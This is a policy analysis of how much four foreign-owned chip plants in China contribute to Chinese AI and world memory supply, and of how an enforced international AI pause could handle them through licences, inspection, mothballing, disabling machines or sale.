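No frontier training run is publicly known to have stalled because of a NAND shortage. Epoch AI's analysis of what limits Huawei's AI systems covers memory, processor manufacturing, packaging, networking and software, but not storage. China could also supply its training centres without the Korean-owned plants, because YMTC has about twice Xi'an's wafer capacity and a government that cared about frontier training would serve those centres before phone makers. Losing Xi'an and Dalian would raise prices and leave ordinary customers short, but would hardly delay a training run.

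### How DRAM becomes HBM

DRAM matters far more, because HBM is the part China lacks most. The research firm SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) points out that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

Manufacturers cannot turn finished chips of DDR5, the standard memory in new computers and servers, into HBM, because they have to plan for the stack before they make the wafer. An HBM stack exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 connections at once, whereas an ordinary DRAM chip has at most 16. The chips in the stack need extra circuits and space for the vertical electrodes, so each one is 35% to 45% larger than a DDR5 chip of the same process and capacity, according to TrendForce figures in I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated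 to Reach 260%*.

The manufacturer then etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon, lines them and fills them with copper to make through-silicon vias (TSVs). It glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds it down to a few tens of micrometres, a hair's thickness or less, which exposes the copper at the back. It cuts up the wafer and bonds eight or twelve of the thin chips in a stack on a base chip that controls the flow of data. It tests the stack, and a packaging company mounts it beside the processor on a finely wired piece of silicon called an interposer. The whole process, from blank wafer to finished package, takes more than six months.

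Taller stacks are more likely to contain a fault. If each added layer has a 97% chance of working, all twelve layers work in about 69% of stacks. If the chance per layer is 90%, only 28% of stacks work. The example leaves out faults in the chips themselves, but it shows how a modest difference in skill becomes a large difference in output. TrendForce calls the yield of the vertical connections a critical bottleneck at 12 or 16 layers.

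Wuxi does only the first part of this work, and only for ordinary DRAM. Its 1a process is advanced enough for HBM, since CXMT used an older 16 nm-class process to build HBM3, which is two generations behind the newest HBM. But to supply HBM chips, the plant would need SK Hynix's HBM designs and masks, tools to make the vertical connections, and a partner to stack and test the chips.

### What Chinese HBM makers can do in 2026

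CXMT leads the Chinese firms. In late October 2026 it planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, which is one generation behind the newest. Only 20% to 30% of its chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. These figures come from two unnamed people quoted in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report. One of them said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in testing.

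Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the Beijing company Cambricon are testing CXMT's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with their processors and could use it in products in 2027, according to The Investor. The same report includes an estimate that CXMT is three to five years behind the leading producers. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research called CXMT's HBM "unproven at scale".

Other Chinese producers are smaller or further behind. Since early 2024, XMC in Wuhan has been building a line for 3,000 HBM wafers a month, but it has no confirmed production, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT's HBM packaging plant in Shanghai is due by the end of 2026 with capacity for about 30,000 units a month. The units are probably wafers, since SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by then.

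Forecasts for 2026 differ less in the number of accelerators (AI processors with their memory) than in the amount of memory. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about two million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which use eight stacks each. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 accelerators using Chinese HBM is for Huawei's 950DT, which uses four. That implies about 1.2 million stacks from CXMT and XMC together, including those sold to Huawei's rivals. Even this may be too high, as Tom's Hardware reported in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume.

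Until now, most of the HBM in Chinese accelerators has come from Korea. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sold Chinese customers 11.4 million stacks, including 7 million in the month between when the US announced controls in December 2024 and when they took full effect. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Samsung's only memory plant in China makes NAND, so closing it would not have reduced that supply.

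### Wafers for a million accelerators

It is unclear whether China's HBM makers would have any use for Wuxi's wafers. Estimating how much AI computing the wafers could support requires knowing the amount of memory in each accelerator, the capacity of each memory chip and the number of working chips per wafer.

Huawei's Ascend 950DT has either 96 GB or 144 GB of HBM. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives the usual capacity of an HBM3E chip as 24 gigabits, or 3 GB. Each 950DT therefore needs 32 or 48 of these chips.

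The chip's size is less certain. *HBM4E die size points to a memory supply bottleneck through 2030*, an entry on the link-collecting site Backlist, gives 145 to 150 square millimetres for a newer 32-gigabit chip. A 24-gigabit chip on an older process holds less but has larger cells, so 150 square millimetres is a cautious assumption. A 300 mm wafer fits about 417 chips of that size. The table uses SK Hynix's reported yield of 70% and the middle of CXMT's range, 25%. It assumes each yield covers every step from wafer to finished stack, and compares the result with Wuxi's output of about 185,000 wafers a month.

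| Memory per accelerator | Working chips for a million accelerators | Wafers at 70% yield | Wafers at 25% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 GB | 32 million | 110,000 (0.6 months of Wuxi) | 307,000 (1.7 months) |
| 144 GB | 48 million | 164,000 (0.9 months of Wuxi) | 460,000 (2.5 months) |

The low-yield column assumes about 104 working chips a wafer. Epoch AI's model offers a rough check on that figure. In the model, CXMT's HBM lines grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, a wafer takes five months to become a finished accelerator, and Huawei gets three-quarters of the output. If the growth is steady, the model's estimate of 240,000 accelerators implies 80 to 90 usable chips a wafer, which is close to 104.

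The high-yield column may be optimistic. 0dev's *Micron Reveals HBM Requires Three Times More Wafer Area Than DDR5*, an anonymous blog post, reports that HBM takes three times the wafer area of DDR5 for the same capacity, while TrendForce's older figures imply about twice. Even if a wafer gave only half as many working chips as the table assumes, Wuxi could supply enough HBM for a million of the larger accelerators in under two months at SK Hynix's yield.

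So a million accelerators need at most a few months of one plant's wafers, and China can get those wafers without Wuxi. CXMT's three fabs can start about 300,000 wafers a month, and its HBM lines will take about a tenth of that at the end of 2026. Patel and colleagues calculate that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half of CXMT's capacity. But China has not yet installed the equipment to convert enough lines to HBM. Raising CXMT's yield from 25% to 70% would also give 2.8 times as many stacks from the same wafers.

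The limit is therefore stacking and the vertical connections it requires. Much of the equipment for both comes from coalition countries. Epoch AI's list of suppliers includes Lam Research and Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron and Disco of Japan. US controls already cover some of these machines, but Tokyo Electron can still sell its etching tools for the vertical connections. A few suppliers are outside the coalition, such as SUSS MicroTec of Germany and EV Group of Austria, which make machines for bonding wafers to carriers. Patel and colleagues argue that well-aimed sanctions could slow CXMT's conversion "massively". A coalition worried about Chinese HBM would gain more by blocking sales of these tools than by closing Wuxi.

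Wuxi would be more dangerous if China solved the stacking problem. With SK Hynix's HBM designs and yields, a year of Wuxi's wafers could supply memory for about 13 million 950DT accelerators, equivalent to nearly 7 million H100e, or almost eight times Huawei's total output in 2026. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that the plant had somehow acquired the designs and tools and that Korea was still doing the plant's EUV steps. If CXMT could stack chips that well, it would already be making large amounts of HBM on its own wafers.

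### Accelerators without HBM

Epoch AI expects half of this year's Ascend processors to be the 950PR model, which it thinks uses the kind of low-power DRAM found in phones. Tom's Hardware says the card built on this chip has HBM. Epoch AI seems more likely to be right, because the memory is too slow to be modern HBM, a purported photograph shows it too far from the processor for HBM, and China had almost no HBM of its own when production began.

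Wuxi could help more directly with an accelerator of this kind, because the memory doesn't need to be stacked. Huawei's 750,000 chips need about 96 million GB, which is between one and two weeks of Wuxi's output on the assumptions above and with HBM taking 1.7 to 3 times the wafer area of ordinary DRAM. SK Hynix would have to sell Huawei suitable chips, or Chinese buyers would have to obtain them by other means. Wuxi can make DDR5, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giants' China Investments Soar in 2025* (2026). DDR5 would need a different connection to the processor from low-power DRAM.

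CXMT can already supply this memory itself, so Wuxi's contribution would be indirect. If Wuxi kept serving Chinese phone and server makers, CXMT could move more of its own lines to AI products without causing a domestic shortage. This effect is small now, while HBM takes less than a tenth of CXMT's wafers, but it would grow if the share reached the 20% that SemiAnalysis expects for 2028.

These chips also don't suit training very well. Training a large model moves huge amounts of data in and out of memory, and the 950PR moves data at half the speed of the older 910C. Huawei designed it for the first stage of answering a user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic but moves less data. Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for leading models. Chinese developers might still train on the 950PR, and accept slower runs, if they had nothing better.

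### An upper bound for Nanjing

Nanjing makes logic chips, so it could in principle make AI processors itself. Nvidia's V100 from 2017 is an example of what the plant's technology can produce. TSMC made it on a 12 nm process closely related to its 16 nm one, and Nanjing runs both. The chip measured 815 square millimetres, close to the largest a lithography machine can print in a single exposure.

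A wafer of diameter d holds roughly πd²/4A − πd/√(2A) whole chips of area A. The second term subtracts the partial chips at the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a chip of 815 square millimetres, this gives 86.7 − 23.3, or about 63 chips.

TrendForce's *TSMC Dismisses Nanjing Risks as VEU Expires* (2025) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's figures of 20,000 wafers a month at 16 and 12 nm and 40,000 at 28 and 22 nm for the Nanjing plant. If half the chips work, the 16 and 12 nm lines could make 630,000 V100-class processors a month. Each performs up to 125 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, compared with 989 trillion for an H100, so the monthly total equals about 80,000 H100s. A year's output would equal about 950,000 H100s, slightly more than Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026.

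Two of the inputs could be off by a third or more. The assumed yield may be too low, since the process is mature and Nvidia sold V100s with a few of their processing units switched off, which made many faulty chips usable. At a 70% yield, the total would be 110,000 H100e a month. The wafer figure may be too high. Taiwan's economy ministry puts Nanjing at roughly 3% of TSMC's capacity, and TSMC reports a total of more than 17 million wafers a year. That implies about 43,000 wafers a month for the whole plant, compared with 60,000 in the newspaper's estimate. If the newer lines are smaller by the same proportion, the bound falls to about 56,000 H100e a month.

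Even so, the bound is large compared with China's supply. What it ignores matters more.

A **memory** shortage would stop production first. Each V100 carries four HBM stacks, so making 630,000 processors a month would take 2.5 million stacks a month, twice what Epoch AI's figures imply Chinese makers will produce in all of 2026. If those makers gave Nanjing every stack they produced in 2026, it could complete about 310,000 processors, equivalent to 39,000 H100s. The same stacks would provide four times as much computing in Huawei's 950DT. An old processor could use shorter stacks, which need fewer chips and are easier to build, but workers would still have to bond and test as many stacks.

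**Packaging** is another obstacle. Producing at the bound for a year would mean mounting 7.6 million processors and their memory on interposers. That is five times the number of Ascend processors Huawei will make in 2026, and only some of those Ascend processors need HBM packaging.

China would also need a chip design. The V100 belongs to Nvidia, so a Chinese company would have to adapt one of its own chips to TSMC's process, have new masks made, and wait months for the first wafers. The calculation assumes that this chip would take the entire output of the newer lines, leaving nothing for their present customers.

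TSMC would have to agree to all this, and since November 2026 it has reportedly refused affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below without a US licence. The Straits Times reports that its new guidance also requires staff to check customers' owners, packaging firms and shipping routes, even for orders placed through overseas intermediaries. Beijing could get round a refusal by taking over the plant, but would then have to run it without TSMC.

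The processors would be inefficient even if China got them. Matching one H100 takes about eight V100s, which together draw 2,400 watts, more than three times the H100's 700. A training system equal to 100,000 H100s would need about 790,000 V100s. Processors spend more time exchanging data instead of calculating as more of them share a training run, so the real gap would be wider than the gap in peak speed.

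China already makes better logic chips than Nanjing does. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, and calculated that the Ascend range needs at most 20,000. As long as memory is scarcer than processors, Nanjing's slower processors would add almost nothing. They would become useful if SMIC's 7 nm lines broke down for lack of foreign parts and China's HBM supply had meanwhile improved, but Nanjing would have lost its foreign parts too.

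TSMC has contributed far more to Chinese AI through its other fabs. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend chips from TSMC in violation of US export controls and used them for much of its production in 2024 and 2025. Those were 7 nm chips, which the Nanjing plant cannot make.

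## What stopping the plants would cost each side

The four plants would add little to Chinese AI training, but the three Korean-owned ones are very important to the world's memory supply. Their value as a hostage or a bargaining chip depends on how much memory they make and how hard that memory would be to replace. Both are unusually high in 2026 because memory is very scarce.

### The plants' share of world memory

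Multiplying each plant's share of its owner's output by the owner's share of the world market gives a rough estimate of the plant's share of world output. The plant shares below are press and industry estimates from 2026, and the market shares are for the third quarter of 2026. The NAND market shares are shares of bits shipped, from Choi's *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (2026). For DRAM, the best available figure is a share of revenue, from TrendForce data in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

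| Plant | Share of owner's output | Owner's world share | Plant's world share | Value of output per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | 33–40% of NAND | 24% | 8–10% of NAND | US$9–11 billion |
| Dalian | 30–40% of NAND | 21% | 6–8% of NAND | US$5–7 billion |
| Wuxi | 30–40% of DRAM | 28.7% | 9–11% of DRAM | US$17–22 billion |

Xi'an and Dalian together make 14% to 18% of the world's NAND, and Wuxi makes about a tenth of the world's DRAM. The last column applies the same plant shares to the owners' third-quarter revenue. NAND revenue was US$28.0 billion for Samsung and US$17.7 billion for SK Hynix, according to TrendForce figures in 聯合新聞網's *最新記憶體產業研究！全產品漲價助攻 Kioxia重回全球排名第三*. SK Hynix's DRAM revenue was US$55.3 billion. The calculation assumes that the Chinese plants' chips sell at the owner's average price.

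The DRAM estimate is the weaker one. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) gives SK Hynix only 24.9% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter, which would put Wuxi at 7% to 10%. Wuxi's production can hardly have changed that much in three months. SK Hynix's revenue share moved with prices because the company sold a high proportion of HBM, whose price was rising more slowly than that of ordinary memory. A tenth of world DRAM, give or take two percentage points, is a reasonable estimate for Wuxi.

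Samsung's Xi'an plant used to matter more. When the city went into lockdown in late 2021, the plant had 42.5% of Samsung's NAND capacity and 15.3% of the world's, according to TrendForce estimates reported in TelecomLead's *Samsung and Micron have presence in Xi'an which faces lockdown*. Those figures are measured in wafers and the new ones in bits, so they are not strictly comparable. The 2021 figures imply that Samsung then had 36% of world NAND capacity, against 24% of shipments now, so much of the fall in Xi'an's world share came from Samsung losing ground to other makers.

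### The shortage of 2026

AI data centres have bought memory faster than chipmakers can add capacity. World NAND revenue in the third quarter was about five times that of a year earlier, while shipments grew by only 14%, according to Choi, so the average price per bit must have more than quadrupled. DRAM followed the same pattern, with third-quarter shipments up about 4% on the previous quarter and the average price reaching US$1.90 per gigabit, according to 박 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*.

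New factories will not help soon. Samsung expects no meaningful increase in its wafer capacity before 2028. TrendForce's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026) notes that manufacturers are spending mainly on DRAM and HBM, so the wait for NAND may be longer. Counterpoint Research expects most new NAND capacity to start up in 2029 or later, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026*.

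Customers have also reserved much of the existing capacity. The Japanese NAND maker Kioxia has allocated all of its 2027 output, and SK hynix (2026) has signed long-term agreements for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028. If SK hynix's Chinese plants stopped, the remaining 60% to 70% of its output would barely cover those agreements, leaving almost nothing for customers without a contract.

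Some of the promised chips could not come from anywhere else. Solidigm, which gets all its NAND from Dalian, sells every drive it makes, according to Tom's Hardware. It also plans two more generations of the same floating-gate design, so it will keep depending on the plant unless it builds another factory. Data centres could buy large drives from Samsung, Kioxia or the American firm SanDisk instead, but those companies have already sold most of their output.

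Forecasters disagree about how long the shortage will last. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, but it benefits when customers believe that and sign long contracts. Counterpoint expects NAND supply to stay tight through 2027, whereas TrendForce forecasts a surplus that year. How long it lasts matters a good deal for the hostage view, because a threat to stop the plants would have been much weaker in the 2023 slump, when SK Hynix voluntarily cut output at Wuxi.

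### A sudden halt

There seems to be no public model of a sudden halt at the four plants. The closest estimates are for an 18-day strike that Samsung's largest union planned for May and June 2026. *Samsung's union strike puts 3-4% of global DRAM supply at risk*, a Borecraft blog post, gives its estimate in the title. The Korean news agency News1, cited by TrendForce, estimated a possible loss of 2% to 4% of supply and warned that even this could raise prices in such a tight market. Neither estimated the size of the price increase. Losing Wuxi would remove at least twice as much DRAM for far longer than 18 days.

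The Xi'an lockdown is a less useful test, because Samsung was still operating normally early in the lockdown and TrendForce expected output to fall slightly at most (TechCentral).

A simple calculation of the possible effect uses the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. If a share q of supply disappears and the elasticity is e, the price has to rise by a factor of (1 − q)^(−1/e) before buyers want only what is left. The table assumes that all three Korean-owned plants stop, removing 16% of the world's NAND and 10% of its DRAM, based on the middle of each range for the plants' shares. The elasticities are also assumptions. The last two columns compare each company's memory revenue with its level in the third quarter of 2026.

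| Elasticity | NAND price | DRAM price | Samsung's memory revenue | SK Hynix's memory revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices do not change | 0 | 0 | −10% | −35% |
| 1 | +19% | +11% | +1% | −27% |
| 0.5 | +42% | +23% | +14% | −17% |
| 0.25 | +101% | +52% | +46% | +7% |

Samsung could gain overall, because it makes all its DRAM in Korea and would sell it at higher prices. SK Hynix would lose unless prices rose by half or more. Micron, Kioxia and SanDisk, which have no comparable plants in China, would gain in every case where prices rise. In a shortage, customers would pay for much of the plant owners' losses through higher prices.

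Actual price increases would probably be smaller than calculated at first. Nearly half of DRAM purchases come under long-term agreements with price ceilings, according to TrendForce's figures. Makers of phones and personal computers are also close to the limit of what they can pay, so they would buy less, and demand would be more elastic than the calculation assumes. The calculation leaves out the cost of writing off the plants and any further Chinese retaliation.

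Beijing could do more damage to one company by stopping a single plant than by stopping them all. If only Samsung's Xi'an plant stopped and the elasticity were 0.5, NAND prices would rise by about 20%. Samsung's memory revenue would fall by about 7%, while SK Hynix's would rise by about US$3.6 billion a quarter. The two companies would then have opposite interests and would give Seoul different advice.

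### Memory costs for AI in the coalition's countries

A halt would quickly affect American cloud companies. Memory accounts for about a third of spending on AI data centres, according to research by the bank Macquarie reported in 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年*. If all memory cost 25% more, a new data centre would cost about 8% more.

The plants make no HBM, but a halt could still reduce its supply. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that chipmakers moved some of their Korean lines back to ordinary DRAM when its price rose faster than that of HBM. Losing Wuxi would give them another reason to do so, and that would tighten the supply of the memory AI processors need most.

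A pause would probably ease the shortage only a little, even though the coalition would presumably have stopped its own frontier training too. TrendForce attributes third-quarter growth in NAND sales mainly to running AI models, not to training them. Models that carry out long tasks store large amounts of intermediate work on fast drives to avoid repeating it. A halt on frontier training would leave that demand in place, and governments would have to defend higher prices for everyday AI services and for phones.

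### What China would lose

Samsung and SK Hynix supply half of China's NAND, which may be about as much as their plants in China make. YMTC had 14% of world NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026 and 38.5% of the Chinese market. If it sold everything at home, and if both figures count bits, China would account for 36% of world demand, and Samsung and SK Hynix's half would equal 18% of world output. The 18% is an upper limit because YMTC exports some of its chips, but it is close to the 14% to 18% of world output that the Xi'an and Dalian plants make.

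Chinese buyers might not lose all of that supply. The Korean companies could send chips from Korea unless the coalition forbade it, but most of those chips are already under contract to other customers.

YMTC would need about three years to replace the NAND output of Xi'an and Dalian, or less than two to replace Xi'an alone, if it kept adding output at its recent pace. Its shipments grew by about 50% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, an increase equal to roughly 5% of today's world output. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) lists three planned YMTC fabs of 100,000 wafers a month each, which together would exceed the 180,000 to 220,000 at the two Korean-owned NAND plants. CXMT's expected growth in 2027 would replace only about half of Wuxi's DRAM wafers.

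Under an enforced pause, the plants' lost output would be very hard to replace if YMTC and CXMT could not get foreign machines. China's phone, computer and server makers would bear most of the shortage, since the government could meet AI developers' small needs first.

CXMT and YMTC would profit. CXMT's third-quarter revenue was 118.7 billion yuan, seven times as much as a year earlier, and its gross margin was almost 90%. Another rise in prices would be almost entirely profit, which CXMT could spend on Chinese equipment and better HBM. Stopping the plants would therefore help finance the companies the coalition most wants to hold back.

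The loss of jobs and local income looks small for a country of China's size, but not for the cities that host the plants. Samsung's manufacturing subsidiary in Xi'an had sales of 8.6 trillion won (about US$6 billion) in 2025, down about 2.5 trillion from 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung's U.S. Semiconductor Sales Surpass Set Division for Second Year*. Only part of that stays in the city as wages, taxes and payments to local suppliers. Many of SK Hynix's engineers in China could find work at CXMT or YMTC, so closing its Wuxi plant would spread the know-how that supporters of tighter controls fear is already leaking.

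The effect on other foreign investors would depend on who stopped the plants. If Beijing did, companies with factories in China would see that a political dispute could put their property at risk, as Nexperia's owners and managers have already found. If the coalition did, companies would see that Washington can make a factory in China worthless, and Beijing could present itself as the more reliable partner. Companies have so far tolerated a great deal of risk. After four years of American restrictions, a senior SK Hynix executive told Korea JoongAng Daily that the company had no plans to scale back in China.

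### A slow decline

If BIS strictly enforced its policy against upgrades and expansion, the loss would be much slower. The plants would make as many chips as before but become less important as production elsewhere grew.

World NAND shipments rose by 14% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If that growth continued, a plant with constant output would lose about 12% of its world share each year and half of it in a little over five years. Xi'an and Dalian would fall from about 16% of world NAND to 8% in that time.

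The shift could come faster within Samsung. If its Korean fabs all moved to a process that fits 50% more bits on each wafer and Xi'an did not, Xi'an would still process a third of the company's NAND wafers but would make only a quarter of its NAND bits.

A slow decline would give the owners time to put their next investments in Korea or the United States, and their customers time to sign contracts elsewhere. By 2029, when Counterpoint expects most of the new NAND capacity to come online, losing the Chinese plants would hurt much less.

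Licensing delays could turn a slow decline into a series of partial stoppages. When Washington first considered ending the plants' standing permission, the Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily News warned that case-by-case reviews might take three to six months per application, according to TrendForce. A single annual licence avoids most of these delays, but a plant that needed something the licence did not cover could still have a group of machines out of use for months.

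Even the MATCH Act, with its ban on new immersion lithography machines, would probably cause the plants to decline slowly rather than halt suddenly. It has an exception for existing plants whose owners are based outside the countries of concern, which could spare Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian its toughest restrictions (TrendForce).

### Who loses more

Of the three companies, SK Hynix has the most at stake. Its two Chinese plants make 30% to 40% of its memory, and memory is nearly all it sells. Samsung's Xi'an plant brought in roughly 7% to 8% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. This estimate is based on the plant's share of NAND output, the 171.5 trillion won in revenue that Samsung (2026) reported, and an exchange rate of about 1,500 won to the dollar. TSMC earns 2.4% of its revenue in Nanjing. *Revocation of U.S. Waivers Raises Disruption Risk for Memory Players in China*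 (Wang, 2025), written before the shortage began, also ranked both memory makers as far more exposed than TSMC.

SK Hynix would survive a halt. In the third quarter it made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on sales of 104.6 trillion. If it had lost 35% of those sales and saved nothing on costs, it would still have earned about 47 trillion. That is a drop of more than two-fifths, and the tax it pays in South Korea would also fall over time. Seoul therefore has a large financial reason to avoid a halt, while Taipei has almost none. Taiwan's smaller DRAM makers would probably gain. Nanya's revenue rose by 60% in the third quarter as it filled gaps left by the largest suppliers.

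If Beijing blocked exports but the plants kept running, the coalition would clearly lose more than China. Chinese buyers would keep the chips that now go abroad, while foreign customers would have to find replacements in a market with almost none to spare. That advantage would last only while the plants had parts and materials.

If production stopped suddenly, the coalition's firms would lose more money than China would, but China would probably have the worse memory shortage. The plants' output was worth US$31 billion to US$40 billion in the third quarter, nearly all of it Korean revenue, though the coalition's chipmakers would recover part of that by charging their customers higher prices. China would lose up to half its NAND supply and could not quickly build more capacity. There is good evidence that South Korea has the most to lose of any coalition member, because SK Hynix depends on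 its Chinese plants far more than any other firm does. The comparison between the coalition and China is much less certain, because it depends on how the remaining chips would be shared out, and no public data show how much of Wuxi's DRAM stays in China.

If the plants declined slowly, neither side would lose much in the first two years. After that, the owners would lose more than Chinese buyers if YMTC and CXMT could still buy foreign equipment, because those companies would take the owners' customers. If an enforced pause had cut off that equipment, Chinese buyers would lose more, because the ageing plants would be among their few remaining large sources of memory. This is the least certain of the three cases because it depends on forecasts of demand and new capacity several years ahead, and forecasters already disagree about 2027.

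## How an enforced pause could handle the plants

If a coalition stopped sending chipmaking equipment and parts to China, it would need a separate rule for the four plants, because a blanket ban would degrade its own members' factories along with China's. Researchers have drafted detailed plans for monitoring chip factories under an AI agreement, but they designed those plans for a different situation.

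### What the published proposals say about factories

The fullest plan comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

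To enforce the limit, governments would need to know where the AI chips are, so monitoring would begin in the factory. Inspectors would follow new AI chips from fabrication through testing and packaging to a registered data centre, and would also monitor HBM production. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If an owner closed or converted a monitored factory, a technical body set up by the member states would oversee the work, and monitoring would end once the body was satisfied.

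Scher and colleagues' main precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. For thirteen years it allowed American and Soviet inspectors to visit sites that had made the banned missiles. Inspectors could also permanently monitor factory gates, where they weighed and sometimes X-rayed vehicles big enough to carry a missile. Scher and colleagues accept that chips are harder to check, because nobody can tell what a chip does by looking at its outside.

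States that stayed out of the agreement would face much stricter rules. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone in a non-member state. They would need the technical body's authorisation to sell other chips of 28 nm or newer, or the equipment for making those. The rules depend on the buyer's location, so if China stayed out, they would apply to sales to Samsung's subsidiary in Xi'an even though its parent company is South Korean. The 28 nm threshold covers everything TSMC makes in Nanjing and most of the DRAM made in Wuxi, but the status of Xi'an and Dalian would be unclear because NAND makers classify chips by number of layers, not nanometres.

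Other proposals focus less on factories. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) concludes that many of the ideal technical tools for checking another country's claims about its AI work do not exist yet, but that physical access, such as inspecting data centres, can often replace them. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips keep records of what they train, and that governments monitor the supply chain so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, is mainly about checking how AI chips are used once they are running. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.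 They want governments to track AI chips and build more chip factories at home.

None of these works seems to address a plant that a coalition company owns in a holdout state. MIRI's plan hardly needs to, because it assumes that the United States and China would lead the agreement together, each with a veto.

### Five options

The coalition could keep the plants on maintenance-only licences, let them produce under inspection, mothball them, remove or disable their key machines, or let Chinese companies buy them. Each option needs the consent of different governments and companies, and Beijing could obstruct every option.

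| Option | Who would have to agree | What Beijing could block |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance-only licences | The US, Dutch and Japanese governments; the owners | Parts at customs; the plant's compliance with licence conditions |
| Counting and inspection | The same, plus South Korea, Taiwan and China | Inspectors' entry; production data leaving China |
| Mothballing | The owners, or Seoul and Taipei if they ordered it | The shutdown, by ordering production or keeping managers in China |
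| Removing or disabling machines | The owners and their governments | Shipments out of China; the departure of staff |
| Sale to a Chinese company | Owner and buyer; South Korea or Taiwan; the US, for its machines; Chinese regulators | The sale or its terms |

**Maintenance-only licences** would continue roughly what Washington has done since January 2026. The plants would get parts, materials and repairs, and new machines only as replacements. But once other Chinese fabs had lost their supplies, these four would be the only legal destination in China for many coalition parts. Some of those parts could be diverted, since a component for an etching machine in Xi'an may fit the same model at YMTC. Samsung and SK Hynix could help spot diversion because they run similar lines in Korea and know how many parts a line uses per thousand wafers.

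This option preserves the most value for the plants' owners, so Beijing would still have a hostage. The coalition would also keep its leverage, since it could refuse to renew the licence each year. If the pause collapsed, production would continue as before, on a somewhat older process.

**Counting and inspection** would let the plants sell their chips while outsiders checked what they made. Fabs move wafers in sealed boxes of 25, so Wuxi's 185,000 wafers a month would fill about 250 boxes a day, or roughly ten an hour. A small team at the gate could count them. The team would also have to check that the wafers held ordinary DRAM and not chips designed for HBM, which an engineer could do with a microscope and the plant's design files.

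Inspectors could check a random sample of wafers instead of every one. If a fraction f of the wafers breaks the rules and inspectors examine n at random, the chance that they miss all of the violating wafers is (1 − f)ⁿ. If 5% of wafers break the rules, a sample of 60 would miss them all less than 5% of the time. If 1% do, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 to do as well. At Wuxi, 1% is 1,850 wafers a month, so inspectors would probably detect even a small violation within a month or two, provided the plant could not hide wafers from the sample.

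Inspectors would need visas, and China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without Chinese government approval. Some checks could happen outside China. If SK Hynix does send Wuxi's wafers to Korea for EUV steps, inspectors could examine most of the plant's output there without Beijing's consent. The coalition could also compare reported output with the blank wafers and photoresist it had supplied, though purchases from Chinese suppliers would make that comparison less reliable.

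Inspection would close the leak better than any other option that keeps the plants running, especially if inspectors kept a register of the machines by serial number. It would give Beijing more hostages, since the inspectors might be unable to leave. It would work well as a lever, because the coalition would have evidence on which to grant or refuse a licence. If the pause collapsed, Beijing could expel the inspectors and keep the plants running on whatever supplies they had, but the expulsion would be a clear warning.

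**Mothballing** means stopping production while keeping the cleanroom and machines in good condition for a restart. It would end chip sales, but the equipment would still be in China, and CXMT and YMTC would want to hire the idle staff. Beijing's threat to stop the plants would lose most of its force. The coalition could offer to reopen them, but the reward would come slowly, because engineers would first have to recalibrate the machines and run test wafers. If the pause collapsed, the owners could restart production unless Beijing had given the plants to someone else.

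**Removing or disabling machines** would do the most to stop the equipment from helping Chinese chipmakers. The best targets would be the lithography machines, which China is least able to replace, so the coalition would not have to strip the whole plant. Engineers could take out a small, irreplaceable part, such as a laser or a section of the optics, faster than they could ship a whole machine through Chinese customs. Removing the masks would be easier still, but it would only stop production of the owner's chips, because a Chinese operator would bring its own masks.

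Anyone who did this would run a serious risk of arrest or an exit ban. The coalition would also lose its leverage, since a plant without scanners has little use for spare parts. If the pause then collapsed, the owners would have to order replacements while YMTC and CXMT were trying to buy the same machines.

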